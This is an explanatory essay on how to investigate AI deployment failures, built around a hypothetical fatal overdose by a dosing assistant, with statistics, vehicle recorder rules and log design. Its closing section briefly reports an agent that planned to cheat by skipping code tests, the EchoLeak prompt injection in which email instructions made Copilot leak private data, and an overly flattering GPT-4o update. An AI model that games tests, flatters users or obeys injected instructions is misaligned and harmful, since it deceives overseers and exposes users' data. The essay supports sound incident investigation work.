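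Who benefited is the weakest of these clues when many people could have gained. A competitor, or an investor who had bet against the company's shares, might profit from the assistant's failure, but that is no evidence that either of them touched the model. This evidence counts for more when the harm is selective. A careless edit would probably affect every patient with a similar record, so if the altered instructions applied only to the patient who died, and the person who wrote them stood to inherit, an accident would be very hard to believe.

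## What one failure says about the rest of the fleet

Investigators use replays, swap tests and memory comparisons to examine the copy that failed or the model it ran. They also have the record of the whole fleet, which in the dosing case is one fatal overdose in 100 million recommendations. They have to judge how strong that record is as evidence, weigh it with the test results, and decide whether the other 9,999 copies can stay in use.

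### The failure rates that fit one death

If failures are independent of one another and the fleet should have μ of them on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

A 95% interval for μ leaves out values that would make the observed count too surprising. At the lower end, one or more failures would have had only a 2.5% chance. At the upper end, one or none would have had a 2.5% chance:

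1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 0.025

e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ ≈ 5.6

The true rate could therefore be as low as one overdose per 4 billion recommendations or as high as one per 18 million. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the limits for other counts:

| Failures so far | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 |
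| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |

The calculation assumes that investigators chose the amount of use in advance. If they instead stop counting at the first death, the upper limit is 3.7 rather than 5.6, which makes little practical difference. It matters more that they are counting only because somebody died. If there were 40 similar products, each with a μ of 0.025, we would expect one death among them by now, and investigators would be studying the product that caused it. The lower end of the interval therefore deserves more weight when there are many such products.

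A clean record among the other copies can rule out a common shared flaw, but it is only weak evidence against a rare one. The developer may still argue, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did, that such a record clears the design. Suppose a shared flaw causes one overdose per 100 million recommendations on average, and the other 9,999 copies have made about that many between them. The chance that they caused no overdoses is then e^(−1), or about 37%. If the fault exists only in the failed copy, the chance is close to 100%, so the clean record favours a local fault by a factor of less than three. If the flaw were common enough to cause ten overdoses on average, the chance of a clean record would be about 1 in 22,000.

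### Where a second failure would fall

A single failure has to fall on some copy, so it can't show that this copy is worse than the others, but a second failure on the same copy can. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, each handling the same number of requests. If they all share the flaw, the probability that the second failure falls on the same copy as the first is 1 in 10,000. If only that copy has a fault, the probability is close to 1. A repeat on the same copy multiplies the odds of a local fault by about 10,000. Investigators who had thought a shared flaw 1,000 times more likely than a local fault would now have to consider a local fault ten times more likely.

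The figures change if copies differ in how much they do or what they read:

| Explanation | Chance that a second overdose falls on the same copy |
| --- | --- |
| Lasting fault in that copy only | Close to 1 |
| Damaged protocol page that only its hospital uses | Close to 1 |
| Shared flaw, and this copy handles 5% of all requests | 1 in 20 |
| Outdated build on 500 copies | 1 in 500 |
| Shared flaw, equal use | 1 in 10,000 |
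| Stray particle, equal use | 1 in 10,000 |

A repeat at the same hospital could come from a bad page as easily as from a bad server, so investigators still have to replay the request on a fresh copy. A second overdose on a different copy rules out a fault confined to the first copy as the cause of both.

Google's engineers use this reasoning to find defective processors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for suspecting a core, one of the separate calculating units in a processor. A core is suspect if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes, with at least five crashes in 30 days and crashes in at least three different functions. Repeated crashes in the same function more likely come from a software bug. Later tests confirmed that over 70% of the suspected cores silently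 corrupted data. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain.

Investigators of the overdose can apply such a rule without waiting for another patient to die. Among AI chips that Google knew to be defective, the median chip produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checked work. If a server with a lasting defect runs test calculations continuously, it should therefore make an error about every six or seven weeks.

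### Overdoses that nobody reported

The count of one includes only deaths that somebody connected with the assistant. Hospital staff might have attributed an earlier death to the surgery. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction to drugs. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. If hospitals reported fatal overdoses as rarely, both ends of the interval would rise 25-fold, to 0.6 and 139 deaths per 100 million recommendations.

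Public databases don't close this gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that use AI. Many reports lacked information, and what they did contain was often inaccurate or vague. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how much they use the system, and how often it does harm per use. A single entry can also describe many cases. The researchers searched a public database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

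The developer can learn more by searching its own logs for near misses. If nurses and pharmacists catch nine tenfold overdoses out of ten, one death suggests that they have caught about nine others. Finding those nine on nine different copies would make it untenable to blame a fault in one copy, and it would also narrow the estimate. With ten events, the 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the upper end is less than four times the lower, compared with 220 times for a single event.

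### Weighing the five explanations

Suppose the search finds nothing and investigators have only three test results, all from the failed copy:

- They replayed the request thousands of times on another machine, with the recorded input, state and build, and never got the overdose.
- The log gave "5" a high probability on the night of the death, but its probability on replay is negligible.
- Nobody had restarted the server, and the weights in its memory matched the official ones.

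Bayes' rule combines these results with the prior, which is the probability of each explanation before the tests:

P(cause | evidence) = (prior × likelihoods of the results) / (sum of the same product over all causes)

A likelihood is the probability of getting a result if a given explanation is true. Every number in the table is invented. Investigators would have little data for setting real priors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still nascent.

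| Explanation | Prior | Replay never fails | "5" likely then, not now | Weights match | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peculiar input | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Copy-specific state | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Hardware fault | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 96.3% |
| Tampering | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 3.2% |
| Shared flaw, ordinary input | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.5% |

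For hardware, the product is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0342. The five products add up to about 0.0355, so hardware's share is 0.0342/0.0355, or about 96%.

The likelihoods follow from how each fault works. An overdose caused by a peculiar input or a bad setting should recur on replay, because the record includes both. A shared flaw may need a rare random draw that does not come up again, but the model should give "5" the same probability both times. The figure of 0.001 allows for a mistake in the log. Matching weights are strong evidence against an attacker having altered them, but only weak evidence against a hardware fault, which may never have changed the stored weights.

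Based on the replay result alone, the probability of a shared flaw is 68% and that of a hardware cause is 18%. Adding the recorded probability of "5" nearly rules out a shared flaw and puts hardware at 65% and tampering at 34%. Comparing the weights then distinguishes hardware from tampering.

If the software had not recorded token probabilities, investigators would have only the first and third results. The same calculation would then give a 78% probability of a shared flaw and a 16% probability of a hardware fault. The developer might spend months retraining a sound model while the defective server returned to service.

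### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

In the next table, one prior changes and the others keep their proportions:

| Priors | Hardware, full log | Hardware, no token probabilities | Shared flaw, no token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 96% | 16% | 78% |
| All five equal | 97% | 53% | 42% |
| Shared flaw 0.60 | 95% | 6% | 92% |
| Tampering 0.20 | 86% | 16% | 76% |
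| Hardware 0.005 | 71% | 2% | 91% |
| Hardware 0.001 | 33% | 0.4% | 93% |

With the full log, hardware is still the leading explanation in every row except the last, where tampering leads with 57%. That row may be the most realistic. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data. At their error rate for AI chips, we would expect about 0.05 wrong outputs of any kind in the fleet's 56,000 chip-hours, and few of those would change 0.5 mg to 5 mg and leave the text fluent. Investigators who accept such a low prior for a hardware fault need another test to distinguish it from tampering. For example, if a single recorded score was wrong by a factor of 65,536, a flipped bit would be a much more plausible cause than an attacker.

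The likelihoods can matter even more than the priors. Multiplying them assumes that, for each explanation, one result doesn't affect the chance of the next. Suppose one in five copy-specific faults lies in something the log omits, such as cached computation from another patient's record. The replay would miss such a fault, which would also explain why "5" was likely only that night. The combined likelihood of the first two results for copy-specific state is then about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 instead of 0.02 × 0.001. With the original priors, the probability of copy-specific state becomes 56% and that of hardware falls to 42%. Investigators should therefore confirm that the record of the copy's state was complete before they blame the chip.

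### The Cruise crash and recall

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the software's errors from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

| Time relative to the taxi's impact | What the software did |
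| --- | --- |
| 7.7 to 5.3 seconds before | Predicted that she would clear its lane, and accelerated while she crossed it |
| 4.8 seconds before | Predicted paths for her and the other car that could meet, but did not consider a collision between them |
| 2 seconds before | Lost track of her, then recognized her only intermittently |
| 0.78 seconds before | Failed to brake as she entered its lane, when braking would have avoided contact |
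| Impact, at 18.6 mph | Classified a frontal collision as a side collision |
| 1.83 seconds after | Began to pull over, a twentieth of a second after stopping |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped when the software detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have kept going for up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were in view of one of its cameras throughout. An error in the taxi's map also contributed to the decision to pull over, but the investigation found no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes that designers have to account for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses a system has even when nothing in it has broken.

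Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. The trigger was rare, but every taxi had the software that responded badly to it. The company spent about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations to find out how often this could happen again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates one collision with a risk of serious injury per 10 million to 100 million miles. It describes the crash as a "singular incident" and estimates that all 950 units of the software had the defect. Cruise paused all driverless operations on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, and then recalled every unit.

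The top of Cruise's estimated range is ten times the bottom, whereas a range based only on counting one event would have a top 220 times the bottom. Cruise could narrow the range because it knew the mechanism of the failure and could look for the circumstances that triggered it. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulations, and it came from a company that wanted to resume service.

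How often such a rate produces a collision depends on how many miles the fleet drives. If each of the 950 taxis drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have another such collision every three and a half months to three years on average. The chance of another during the 24 days between the crash and the pause would have been between 2% and 20%. A fleet of 100,000 taxis running the same software and driving the same daily distance would have such a collision every one to ten days.

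The recall corrected only the last error in the chain. Cruise wrote that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was after the impact, but its description of the remedy does not mention the late braking or the failure to foresee the first collision. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, was conducting a broader investigation. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and had found two public reports of Cruise vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks. Near misses like the two in crosswalks could show whether the earlier errors were common.

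### Acting before anyone knows the cause

Regulators can stop a fleet before investigators have an explanation, as they did with the A320s that ran the suspect software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery failures in 2013. According to a US House hearing five months later, the 787 was flying again with a solution to the battery problems, although investigators had still not identified the exact cause.

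A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down. In December the FAA calculated that, unless Boeing corrected MCAS, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In February 2019 a senior FAA official called the Lion Air crash a "one off" event. A second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March.

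The FAA's forecast amounts to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years if all 4,800 planes fly for 30 years. Between the two crashes the fleet grew from about 240 aircraft to 387 and flew for roughly 130 aircraft-years, so under the forecast the chance of a crash in that time was about 1.4%. The second crash was therefore good evidence that the forecast was too low. The agency had assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly when MCAS misfired. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose the aircraft. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

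The head of the FAA later testified that the agency had not really known the root cause at the time. The House Transportation Committee rejected this, because his written answers show that the agency already knew about the sensor and MCAS and had decided to require a design change. Even if he was right, uncertainty about the cause was a poor reason to wait, because the agency already had an estimate of the danger.

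For the dosing assistant, the expected harm from waiting is

deaths = P(shared flaw) × rate × recommendations during the wait

Suppose the fleet makes 2 million recommendations a week and the investigation takes ten weeks. If investigators put the probability of a shared flaw at 78%, and its rate at one death per 100 million recommendations, they should expect it to cause 0.16 deaths in that time. At the upper limit of 5.6 deaths per 100 million, the expected number is about 0.9. If the assistant also prevents one fatal mistake by hospital staff per 10 million recommendations, withdrawing it for ten weeks would lead to two deaths, more than the withdrawal could be expected to prevent.

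Instead of withdrawing the assistant, the developer could add the dose check suggested earlier as a protection against bit flips. If the check blocked 99% of all tenfold overdoses, it would reduce the 0.16 deaths to about 0.002, and hospitals would keep the assistant's benefit. The developer could also suspend recommendations for injected opioids only. Withdrawal makes more sense if no such check exists, or if people have a good substitute, as Cruise's passengers did. Koopman recommends halting the fleet after any major event, partly because doing so earns a company credibility with regulators.

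### When "undetermined" is the right finding

A 5% chance of a lethal flaw can be reason enough for a precaution, but concluding that the flaw killed the patient requires stronger evidence. Investigators should call the cause undetermined when the remaining explanations would all have left the same evidence, or when a reasonable change in the assumptions would make a different explanation the most likely. The dosing case meets the second condition if nobody can tell whether the log captured the cache.

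In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. After 21 months the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, reported that it had found no conclusive evidence to explain the crash. Another 737, USAir flight 427, later crashed fatally, and on Eastwind flight 517 the rudder moved right when the captain commanded left, though that plane survived. In 2001 the board revised its finding on the 1991 crash and named a rudder reversal as the most likely cause. The first wreck had revealed so little because a valve in the rudder's control unit could jam "without leaving any obvious physical evidence", according to the investigators' findings, reproduced in FAA (2022).

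If the board had blamed the pilots or the weather in 1992, it would have been wrong, and airlines would have had less reason to suspect the rudder. But its caution did not protect other 737s in the meantime.

The causes of some faults will stay unknown however well investigators work. Google returned selected chips to their makers after the chips malfunctioned in its data centres, and according to Mitra and colleagues, the makers could not find a fault in 36% of them. Failure rates can also stay unknown. If experts' plausible range for a rate spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend "principled abstention" and treat it as a valid finding. By that standard, one death in 100 million recommendations is too little evidence to support any estimate of the overdose rate.

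When investigators can't determine the cause, their report is more useful if it lists the remaining explanations, the probability of each, and the evidence that would tell them apart. For the overdose, they might write that a hardware fault and a stale cache both fit the evidence, and that they could distinguish the two with a saved cache from a second failure. The operator can then start saving the cache, and keep the suspect server out of service but intact.

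## What a deployed model would have to record

Investigators can tell a stale cache from a faulty chip, or a rare random draw from an altered file, only if the operator was saving the right data before the failure. Car crash investigators face the same problem, and the rules for event data recorders in cars are a good starting point for deciding what an AI system should save.

### What car recorders store

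Nearly all new cars in the US have an event data recorder, although the rules don't require one. Part 563 of the federal transport regulations specifies what a recorder must store. The main signals are the car's speed, the position of the accelerator pedal and whether the brake was on, all stored twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. The recorder must also store details of the impact, the driver's seat belt and the airbags.

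According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a 2022 study found that a five-second recording could miss critical manoeuvres at intersections or before a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore extended the period to 20 seconds and raised the rate to ten readings a second, increasing the readings per signal from about 10 to about 200. The higher rate helps to capture pedal use, because a driver can move a foot from one pedal to the other in the half-second between readings at the old rate.

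The deadline was originally September 2027. After carmakers objected, the regulator let them start with 25% of their production in September 2028 and reach 100% on 1 September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. Part of the objection concerned electrical power. A recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, which it constantly overwrites, and copies them to permanent memory after a crash. If the crash cuts the power, capacitors have to keep the recorder running until the copying is done. Suppliers warned that larger capacitors could require new circuit boards and perhaps new crash tests. A campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, replied that the change needed only minor software updates and a little more memory.

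The recorder saves its data only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset fires. A car can therefore kill somebody without setting off its recorder. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries the person along, it slows by only about 50 × 75/1,875 = 2 km/h. Most of the sudden accelerations that Toyota owners reported would not have set off a recorder either, because the typical incident left no damage.

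The rules also determine which recordings are kept. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data capture* section, the recorder must lock the data from a crash that fires an airbag against overwriting. It also keeps data from up to two events that don't fire an airbag. When there is no space for another, the manufacturer can choose whether the new event replaces an old one or goes unrecorded.

### Who was in control

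An automated vehicle also has to record whether a person or the software was driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a data storage system in every vehicle they cover. The *DSSAD guidance document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, describes two kinds of record. The vehicle makes a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back on an emergency response. After a trigger such as a collision, it also saves detailed movement and sensor data. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction proposed in April, would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

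A fatal crash in Texas shows why both kinds are necessary. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 failed to turn at the end of a residential street in Katy, hit a house at more than 70 mph and killed a woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver told police Tesla's self-driving software was on. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report from 15 July, confirms that he had engaged it. But data recovered from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%.

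If the car had recorded only that the software was on, the record would have supported the driver's account and made the software seem the most likely cause. The pedal reading showed that the driver had commanded the acceleration, assuming the sensor was working. It doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Where a car takes such a reading also matters. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defines "engine throttle" as the acceleration the driver requested, measured at the pedal. If software opened the throttle by itself, the recorder would show that speed rose while the pedal was released, which would be strong evidence that the car was at fault. As with the Toyotas, though, a failed sensor could falsely indicate that the pedal was pressed, so investigators need a second source of evidence. After an earlier Tesla crash in Texas, the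 NTSB used both the recorder and a forensic examination of the steering wheel to establish that somebody had been in the driver's seat.

### The fields of an AI record

A record for the dosing assistant would need the following fields for each recommendation.

| Field | What it helps to test |
| --- | --- |
| Exact context, as token numbers | A peculiar input, or altered instructions |
| Snapshot of the copy's memory, with the date and source of each note | Copy-specific state, or a false memory that an attacker planted |
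| Model and build identifiers | An outdated or faulty build |
| Hash of the loaded weights, including any add-on weights | Tampering, a damaged file or the wrong version |
| Sampling settings and random seed | A wrong setting; whether a rare draw explains the answer |
| Token probabilities | A shared flaw, if they are the same on replay; a hardware fault, tampering or hidden state, if they differ |
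| Machine identity and error counters | A hardware fault |
| Batch information, including which cached results the server reused | Rounding differences, or a stale cache |
| Tool calls and their results | A peculiar input that came from a faulty tool |
| Human overrides and the action finally taken | Whether the model's answer caused the harm at all |

The software should store the context as token IDs because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, "0.5" may be one token or three, and the model may respond differently to each. The software should store the context as it stands after all other software has edited it, since this is what the model processed.

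For tokens that determine a dose, the software should save the score of every token in the vocabulary, which takes about 200 kB per step for 100,000 tokens at two bytes each. Saving only the 20 most likely candidates would take little space, but if a flipped bit cut the score of "0" from 20 to 0.0003, "0" would probably drop out of the top 20, and the log would omit the score that points to a flipped bit. The software should also save the scores before and after it removes unlikely candidates, so that a bug like the one that sometimes dropped Claude's most likely token would show up as a difference between the two lists.

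Hashing the dosing model's 140 GB of weights at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds, so the server can't do it for every answer. It can instead check the weights when it loads them and once an hour afterwards, and each log entry can refer to the latest check. If the checks before and after the fatal recommendation both match, any change to the weights must have appeared and disappeared within that hour.

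Batch information is harder to record fully. In models that route tokens through experts, the routing can depend on other people's requests in the same batch, which the operator may not be allowed to keep. The operator can record the routing instead. For a model with 80 layers that uses eight experts in each, this takes 640 bytes per token at one byte per expert.

The last field serves the same purpose for the dosing assistant as the pedal reading did in Katy. Suppose the assistant recommended 0.5 mg but the nurse entered 5 mg into the pump. If the hospital had recorded only that the nurse was using the assistant, investigators would suspect the model of an error it did not make. The record should include the doses that the model recommended, the nurse approved and the pump delivered. It should also include recommendations that staff rejected, because these near misses help to estimate the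 fleet's failure rate.

Each entry needs a mark showing whether it is complete. Car recorders already store this as a yes or no. In the earlier calculation, allowing for a possible gap in the log more than halved the probability of a hardware fault, so investigators have to know what is missing from the log.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has a comparable list, which includes prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, the exact version, the temperature and the seed. It also includes several useful items missing from the table above. Developers would keep the inputs and outputs of every piece of software around the model, and a log of what changed in each new version. They would also record a tool's state before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An agent's own log can miss this state. A log of browser screenshots, for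 example, won't show that somebody accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

The change log would have helped investigate an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had caused the problem in combination. Investigators can test such a suspicion only if they know every change.

However, the list contains no weight hashes, token probabilities, batch information or hardware error counters. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into how developers built the system, the circumstances of its use, and errors in how the agent handled information. Hardware faults don't appear among them. In the dosing case, someone who logged only the listed items could not have distinguished the bad chip from a shared flaw, because doing so required the recorded probability of "5".

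### What disappears first

Some fields also become unrecoverable sooner than others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears, following a long-standing guideline for investigating ordinary computers. The table applies their nine layers to the dosing assistant, starting with the one that disappears fastest.

| Layer | Example in the dosing case | How to preserve it |
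| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of the AI chip | Cached computation for the patient's record | Temporary buffer |
| Assembled context | The instructions, record and protocol as the model received them | Permanent record |
| Network and tool traffic | The kidney calculator's reply | Permanent record |
| Memory of the host computer | The step that the surrounding program had reached | Temporary buffer |
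| Server logs | Which server handled the request | Permanent record |
| Retrieval store | The hospital's dosing protocols | A saved copy of each version |
| Agent's traces and memory | Notes from earlier patients | A saved copy of each version |
| Weights | The official model file | One copy of each version |
| Training data and its history | Documents about opioid doses | The developer's archive |

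Investigators who arrive after a death should follow this order when collecting whatever they can still reach. They will usually be too late to collect the first three layers unless the operator was already recording them. Even the logs may be missing, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that whether logs exist at all is often the main difficulty.

The ranking puts weights eighth because files on a disk last a long time, but it should be adjusted for the copy loaded into a chip's memory, which is lost when the server restarts. Someone who followed the ranking literally might restart the server to recover its logs and erase the only trace of a flipped bit or a secret change in those weights.

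### A small permanent record and a large temporary one

A token number fits easily into four bytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes

100,000 × 4 bytes = 0.4 MB

The cached computation for the same context is far larger. In each layer of the model, several units called key-value heads each store two lists of numbers for every token, known as the key and the value, which later tokens use to refer back to it. Take a model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads, lists of 128 numbers and two bytes per number. Each token needs

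2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

and 100,000 tokens need about 33 GB. The cache is therefore about 82,000 times larger than the context that produced it.

If all 100 million of the fleet's recommendations had contexts this long, the token numbers would take 40 TB, which fits on a few large disks. The caches would take 3.3 million TB. The other fields add little to the permanent record. Storing the top 20 candidates for each token, at eight bytes per candidate, takes 0.16 MB for an answer of 1,000 tokens, including any written reasoning. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes. The operator can save more space by storing repeated text, such as the standing instructions, once and referring to it by its hash.

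Investigators usually don't need the saved cache, because they can recompute it from the context and the weights. They need it when the original computation may have gone wrong, for example because a chip made an error or the server reused results from another patient's record. The server could store fingerprints of the cache like those Karvonen's team tested, which tolerate the small rounding differences that would change a cryptographic hash completely. With a fingerprint for each token, investigators could see where the computation first departed from a correct one. If it departed exactly where the server started reusing cached results, that would suggest a stale cache.

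The practical design resembles a car recorder. The operator keeps the small record of every request and puts the caches in a rolling buffer, where new ones overwrite the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the software copies the relevant cache to permanent storage before it is overwritten. As in a car, the copying has to continue through the failure, so the server needs enough backup power to finish if the electricity goes off.

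### Triggers, and failures that nobody notices in time

A crash sets off a car's recorder within a fraction of a second. An overdose may not cause visible harm for hours. Suppose a server has a 10 TB buffer and handles one request every ten seconds. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, the buffer holds about 300 caches and covers the last 51 minutes. If hospital staff take six hours on average to notice an overdose, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the cache still exists when they do is

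1 − e^(−51/360) ≈ 13%

With contexts of 5,000 tokens, each cache takes 1.6 GB, so the buffer covers 17 hours and the chance rises to 94%. An operator who knows how long harm typically takes to appear can size the buffer to match.

Automatic triggers can fire before anyone notices a problem, but each misses some causes. The table shows which triggers would fire for each of three possible causes of the overdose.

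| Trigger | Rare random draw | Flipped bit in one score | Missing decimal point in the protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chosen token had a very low probability | Yes | No, because "5" had become likely | No, if the model copied the protocol |
| The first token differs when the software produces it again with the same seed | No | Yes | No |
| A hardware error counter rises | No | Only if the hardware detected the flip | No |
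| The dose is outside the drug's usual range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse or pharmacist rejects the dose | If they notice | If they notice | If they notice |

The range check catches all three, but software that can recognize an abnormal dose should warn the nurse as well as save the cache. Triggers are most valuable where no such check is possible, such as when an agent sends a plausible but wrong message.

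A trigger that responds too often might also fill the storage, and a false alarm could then replace the only recording of a real failure. If one request in 1,000 set it off, the fleet would have saved 100,000 caches over its 100 million recommendations, or about 160 TB at 1.6 GB each. The software can lock any recording connected with a report of harm, under a rule like the one that protects airbag recordings. When it needs space, it can delete the oldest unexplained recordings.

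The operator can also keep a random sample of caches, such as one in 10,000. The sample almost certainly won't include the fatal request, but it may reveal a lasting fault that affected many requests on the same server.

Some harm comes to light only after weeks or months. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that finding delayed or widely spread effects may require operators to keep logs for longer, and that combining several logs can clarify how agents influenced one another. If nobody connects the overdose with the assistant until a month later, investigators can still use the permanent record to test for an unusual input, a wrong setting or a rare random draw. But they will have lost the cache, and if the server stored no fingerprints, they may be unable to tell a stale cache from a faulty chip.

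### Making changes to the log visible

An operator facing a lawsuit may be tempted to edit the log, and an attacker may want to remove traces from it. The IEEE Vehicular Technology Study, an engineering group that commented on the US rules for car data recorders, warned that outsiders could delete data through a car's diagnostic port. It proposed locking the data with digital keys, but a dishonest keyholder could still tamper with it.

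A hash-chained log makes later changes detectable, even changes by the person who runs it:

1. The recorder writes the first entry and calculates a hash from it.
2. For each new entry, it joins the previous hash to the entry and hashes the two together.
3. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to an outside organization, which stores the hash with the time it arrived.
4. After a failure, investigators recalculate the whole chain from the entries.
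5. They compare the results with the hashes that the outside organization holds.

A much simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose the entries are the numbers 5, 12 and 8, and the "hash" is seven times the previous hash plus the new entry, starting from zero:

7 × 0 + 5 = 5

7 × 5 + 12 = 47

7 × 47 + 8 = 337

The recorder sends 337 to the outside organization. If someone later changes the first entry from 5 to 4, the three results become 4, 40 and 288, and the last no longer matches the 337 sent earlier. With this simple formula, they could hide the change by also altering the second entry from 12 to 19, because 7 × 4 + 19 is again 47. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

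Without the third step, whoever controls the log could change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Even with it, if the recorder sends a hash only once an hour, somebody could rewrite up to an hour of entries before it sends the next one. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute uses almost no bandwidth.

If the recorder chains the hash of each entry rather than the entry itself, the operator can later delete a patient's data without breaking the chain. Investigators will still see that an entry existed and is gone.

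The chain can't show that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it, or reveal a request that never entered the log. The hospital can help investigators detect missing requests by numbering the ones it sends and keeping its own count. If it sent 412 requests that night and the log contains 411, investigators know that one is missing.

### Keeping the recorder separate from the model

If one program both generates the answers and writes the log, a failure in that program can also stop the logging, as Barr described in the Camry. If the program mixes up two patients' records, it may also log the answer under the wrong patient.

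A recorder on another machine, through which all requests and answers pass, avoids this. It keeps working when the model's server stops, and can note when the server last responded. But it can't observe the token scores, the seed or the state of the cache, which exist only inside the server. The operator therefore needs at least three sources:

| Source | What it can record | What it can't observe |
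| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate machine between the hospital and the server | Requests, answers, tool calls and times | Anything inside the server |
| The server's management controller, a small independent computer on its circuit board | Restarts, temperatures and hardware errors | What the model was computing |
| The program that runs the model | Assembled context, seed, token scores and batches | Its own undetected mistakes |

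Disagreements between the sources can show where an error arose. If the separate machine received ".5 mg" from the protocol store and the program logged "5 mg", the software between them dropped the decimal point before the model processed the text. If both logged ".5 mg", that software is unlikely to be at fault.

The sources should not share weak points. Two recorders that use the same faulty library to read text may lose the same decimal point, so their agreement is weak evidence that the record is correct. The sources should also not share passwords. An agent that can run commands on its own server might delete or change a log stored there, by mistake or because somebody tricked it. The server should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete old ones, and the agent should have no access to the account that manages the log.

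Running the recorder on a separate machine slows every message slightly and adds a machine that can fail. The operator has to decide whether the assistant should stop making recommendations when the recorder is down, or continue and leave a gap in the record. Stopping is probably safer for a drug dose that a pharmacist can work out by hand. An AI system that controls a ventilator should probably continue and sound an alarm.

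### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text belongs in the permanent record because it can reveal causes that don't appear in the answer. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's written reasoning included its plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public reports whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first possibility calls for a clearer separation between emails and requests, while the second points to a problem in how the model responds to instructions it recognizes as malicious.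 Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell which one occurred.

For the overdose, the model's reasoning would help locate the error. If the reasoning ends with a dose of 0.5 mg but the answer is 5 mg, the error probably occurred when the model produced the answer, for example through a rare sampling draw or a hardware error. If the reasoning already contains 5 mg, investigators should look at what came before that number. They need the original reasoning text because a summary written for users may omit the step where the mistake appeared.

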